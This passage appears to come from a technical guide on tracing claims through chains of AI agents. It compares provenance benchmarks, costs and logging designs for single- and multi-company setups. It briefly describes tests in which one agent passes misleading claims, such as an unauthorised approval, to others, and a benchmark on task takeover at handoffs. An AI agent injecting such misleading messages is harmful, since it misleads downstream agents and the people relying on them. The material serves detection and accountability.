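A builder can trace an error only if the logs connect one agent's output to the next agent's input. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 975 pairs of tasks in three agent-to-agent protocols, including A2A. One task in each pair contained something misleading from a legitimate participant, such as a claim of approval that the sender had no right to give. Attempts to identify the responsible agent from the protocols' own logs alone scored 29.7% on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 95.5% when the evidence linked each message to its use and effect.

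Before the first run, companies that share a chain should therefore agree to record which incoming message each output relied on. The links between custody records can supply part of this information.

### Why an existing benchmark won't do

Wang and colleagues found that none of the 25 benchmark entries they cataloged covers the complete provenance chain, from evidence and tool outputs through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer and any recovery from errors. They grouped the benchmarks into six families and rated each family generously, by its best member. Even so, no family received the top rating for provenance relations, which required labels for at least three of the survey's nine kinds of link. The citation benchmarks, for example, label only support links. No benchmark scored whether a system could repair an error.

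A run can have several defensible provenance graphs. Annotators may disagree about whether an agent depended on a passage it had but didn't need. Planting claims avoids much of this problem, because the tester only has to know which page each claim came from.

Newer benchmarks cover more of the chain. *Agent-Canary-Mas* comes closest to covering all of it because it follows a misleading message to the final outcome, but it doesn't score whether a source supports a claim's final wording. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) tests whether a group can identify the one agent that gave misleading information. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* covers a single handoff. *DataTrace* (2026) has data agents search for the root cause of a fault. A builder still needs a test with planted claims.

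### What to build first

The choice depends mainly on the harm that a wrong claim could do and on whether one company runs all the agents.

| Situation | Add first | Main cost | Test that must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes, one company | A quoted span and page identifier, with the positions and address filled in by the harness | Storing each page and searching it at every hop | All 30 planted claims arrive with the right sentence |
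| Low stakes, several companies | The same span, with the stored page attached | Larger messages and a shared metadata format | The receiver finds all 30 quotations using only what arrived |
| High stakes, one company | The span, joined by one hash to the claim and to a log that the agents can't write | A separate logging service, and a support check at every hop | No lost record or qualifier in 300 claims, and no altered or transplanted record accepted |
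| High stakes, several companies | The same joined record, signed by each company at every handoff | Managing keys, and keeping partners online if they co-sign | The same test across the company boundary, with each company checking the records itself |

The quoted span comes first in every row because it takes little effort to include and preserves the qualifier. A content credential is worth checking when a supplier signs its pages, but too few suppliers do for a chain to depend on credentials.

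Thirty claims are enough when the stakes are low and a person will read the quoted sentence before relying on the claim. For a purchase like the valve order, a loss rate of 9% would be too high, so the builder needs the larger test.

Hu and colleagues verified a record in 0.47 milliseconds per run, and the evidence for a Proof-Carrying Message adds only a few kilobytes. Support checks take more work, because a report with twelve claims that passes through four agents needs 48 of them, each requiring a model call or a person's attention. If only some of them can be run, those at the first handoff should have priority.

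The log in the third row doesn't protect against the company that runs it, and Hu and colleagues' design also assumes an honest recorder. Chains that several companies share therefore need the signatures in the fourth row.
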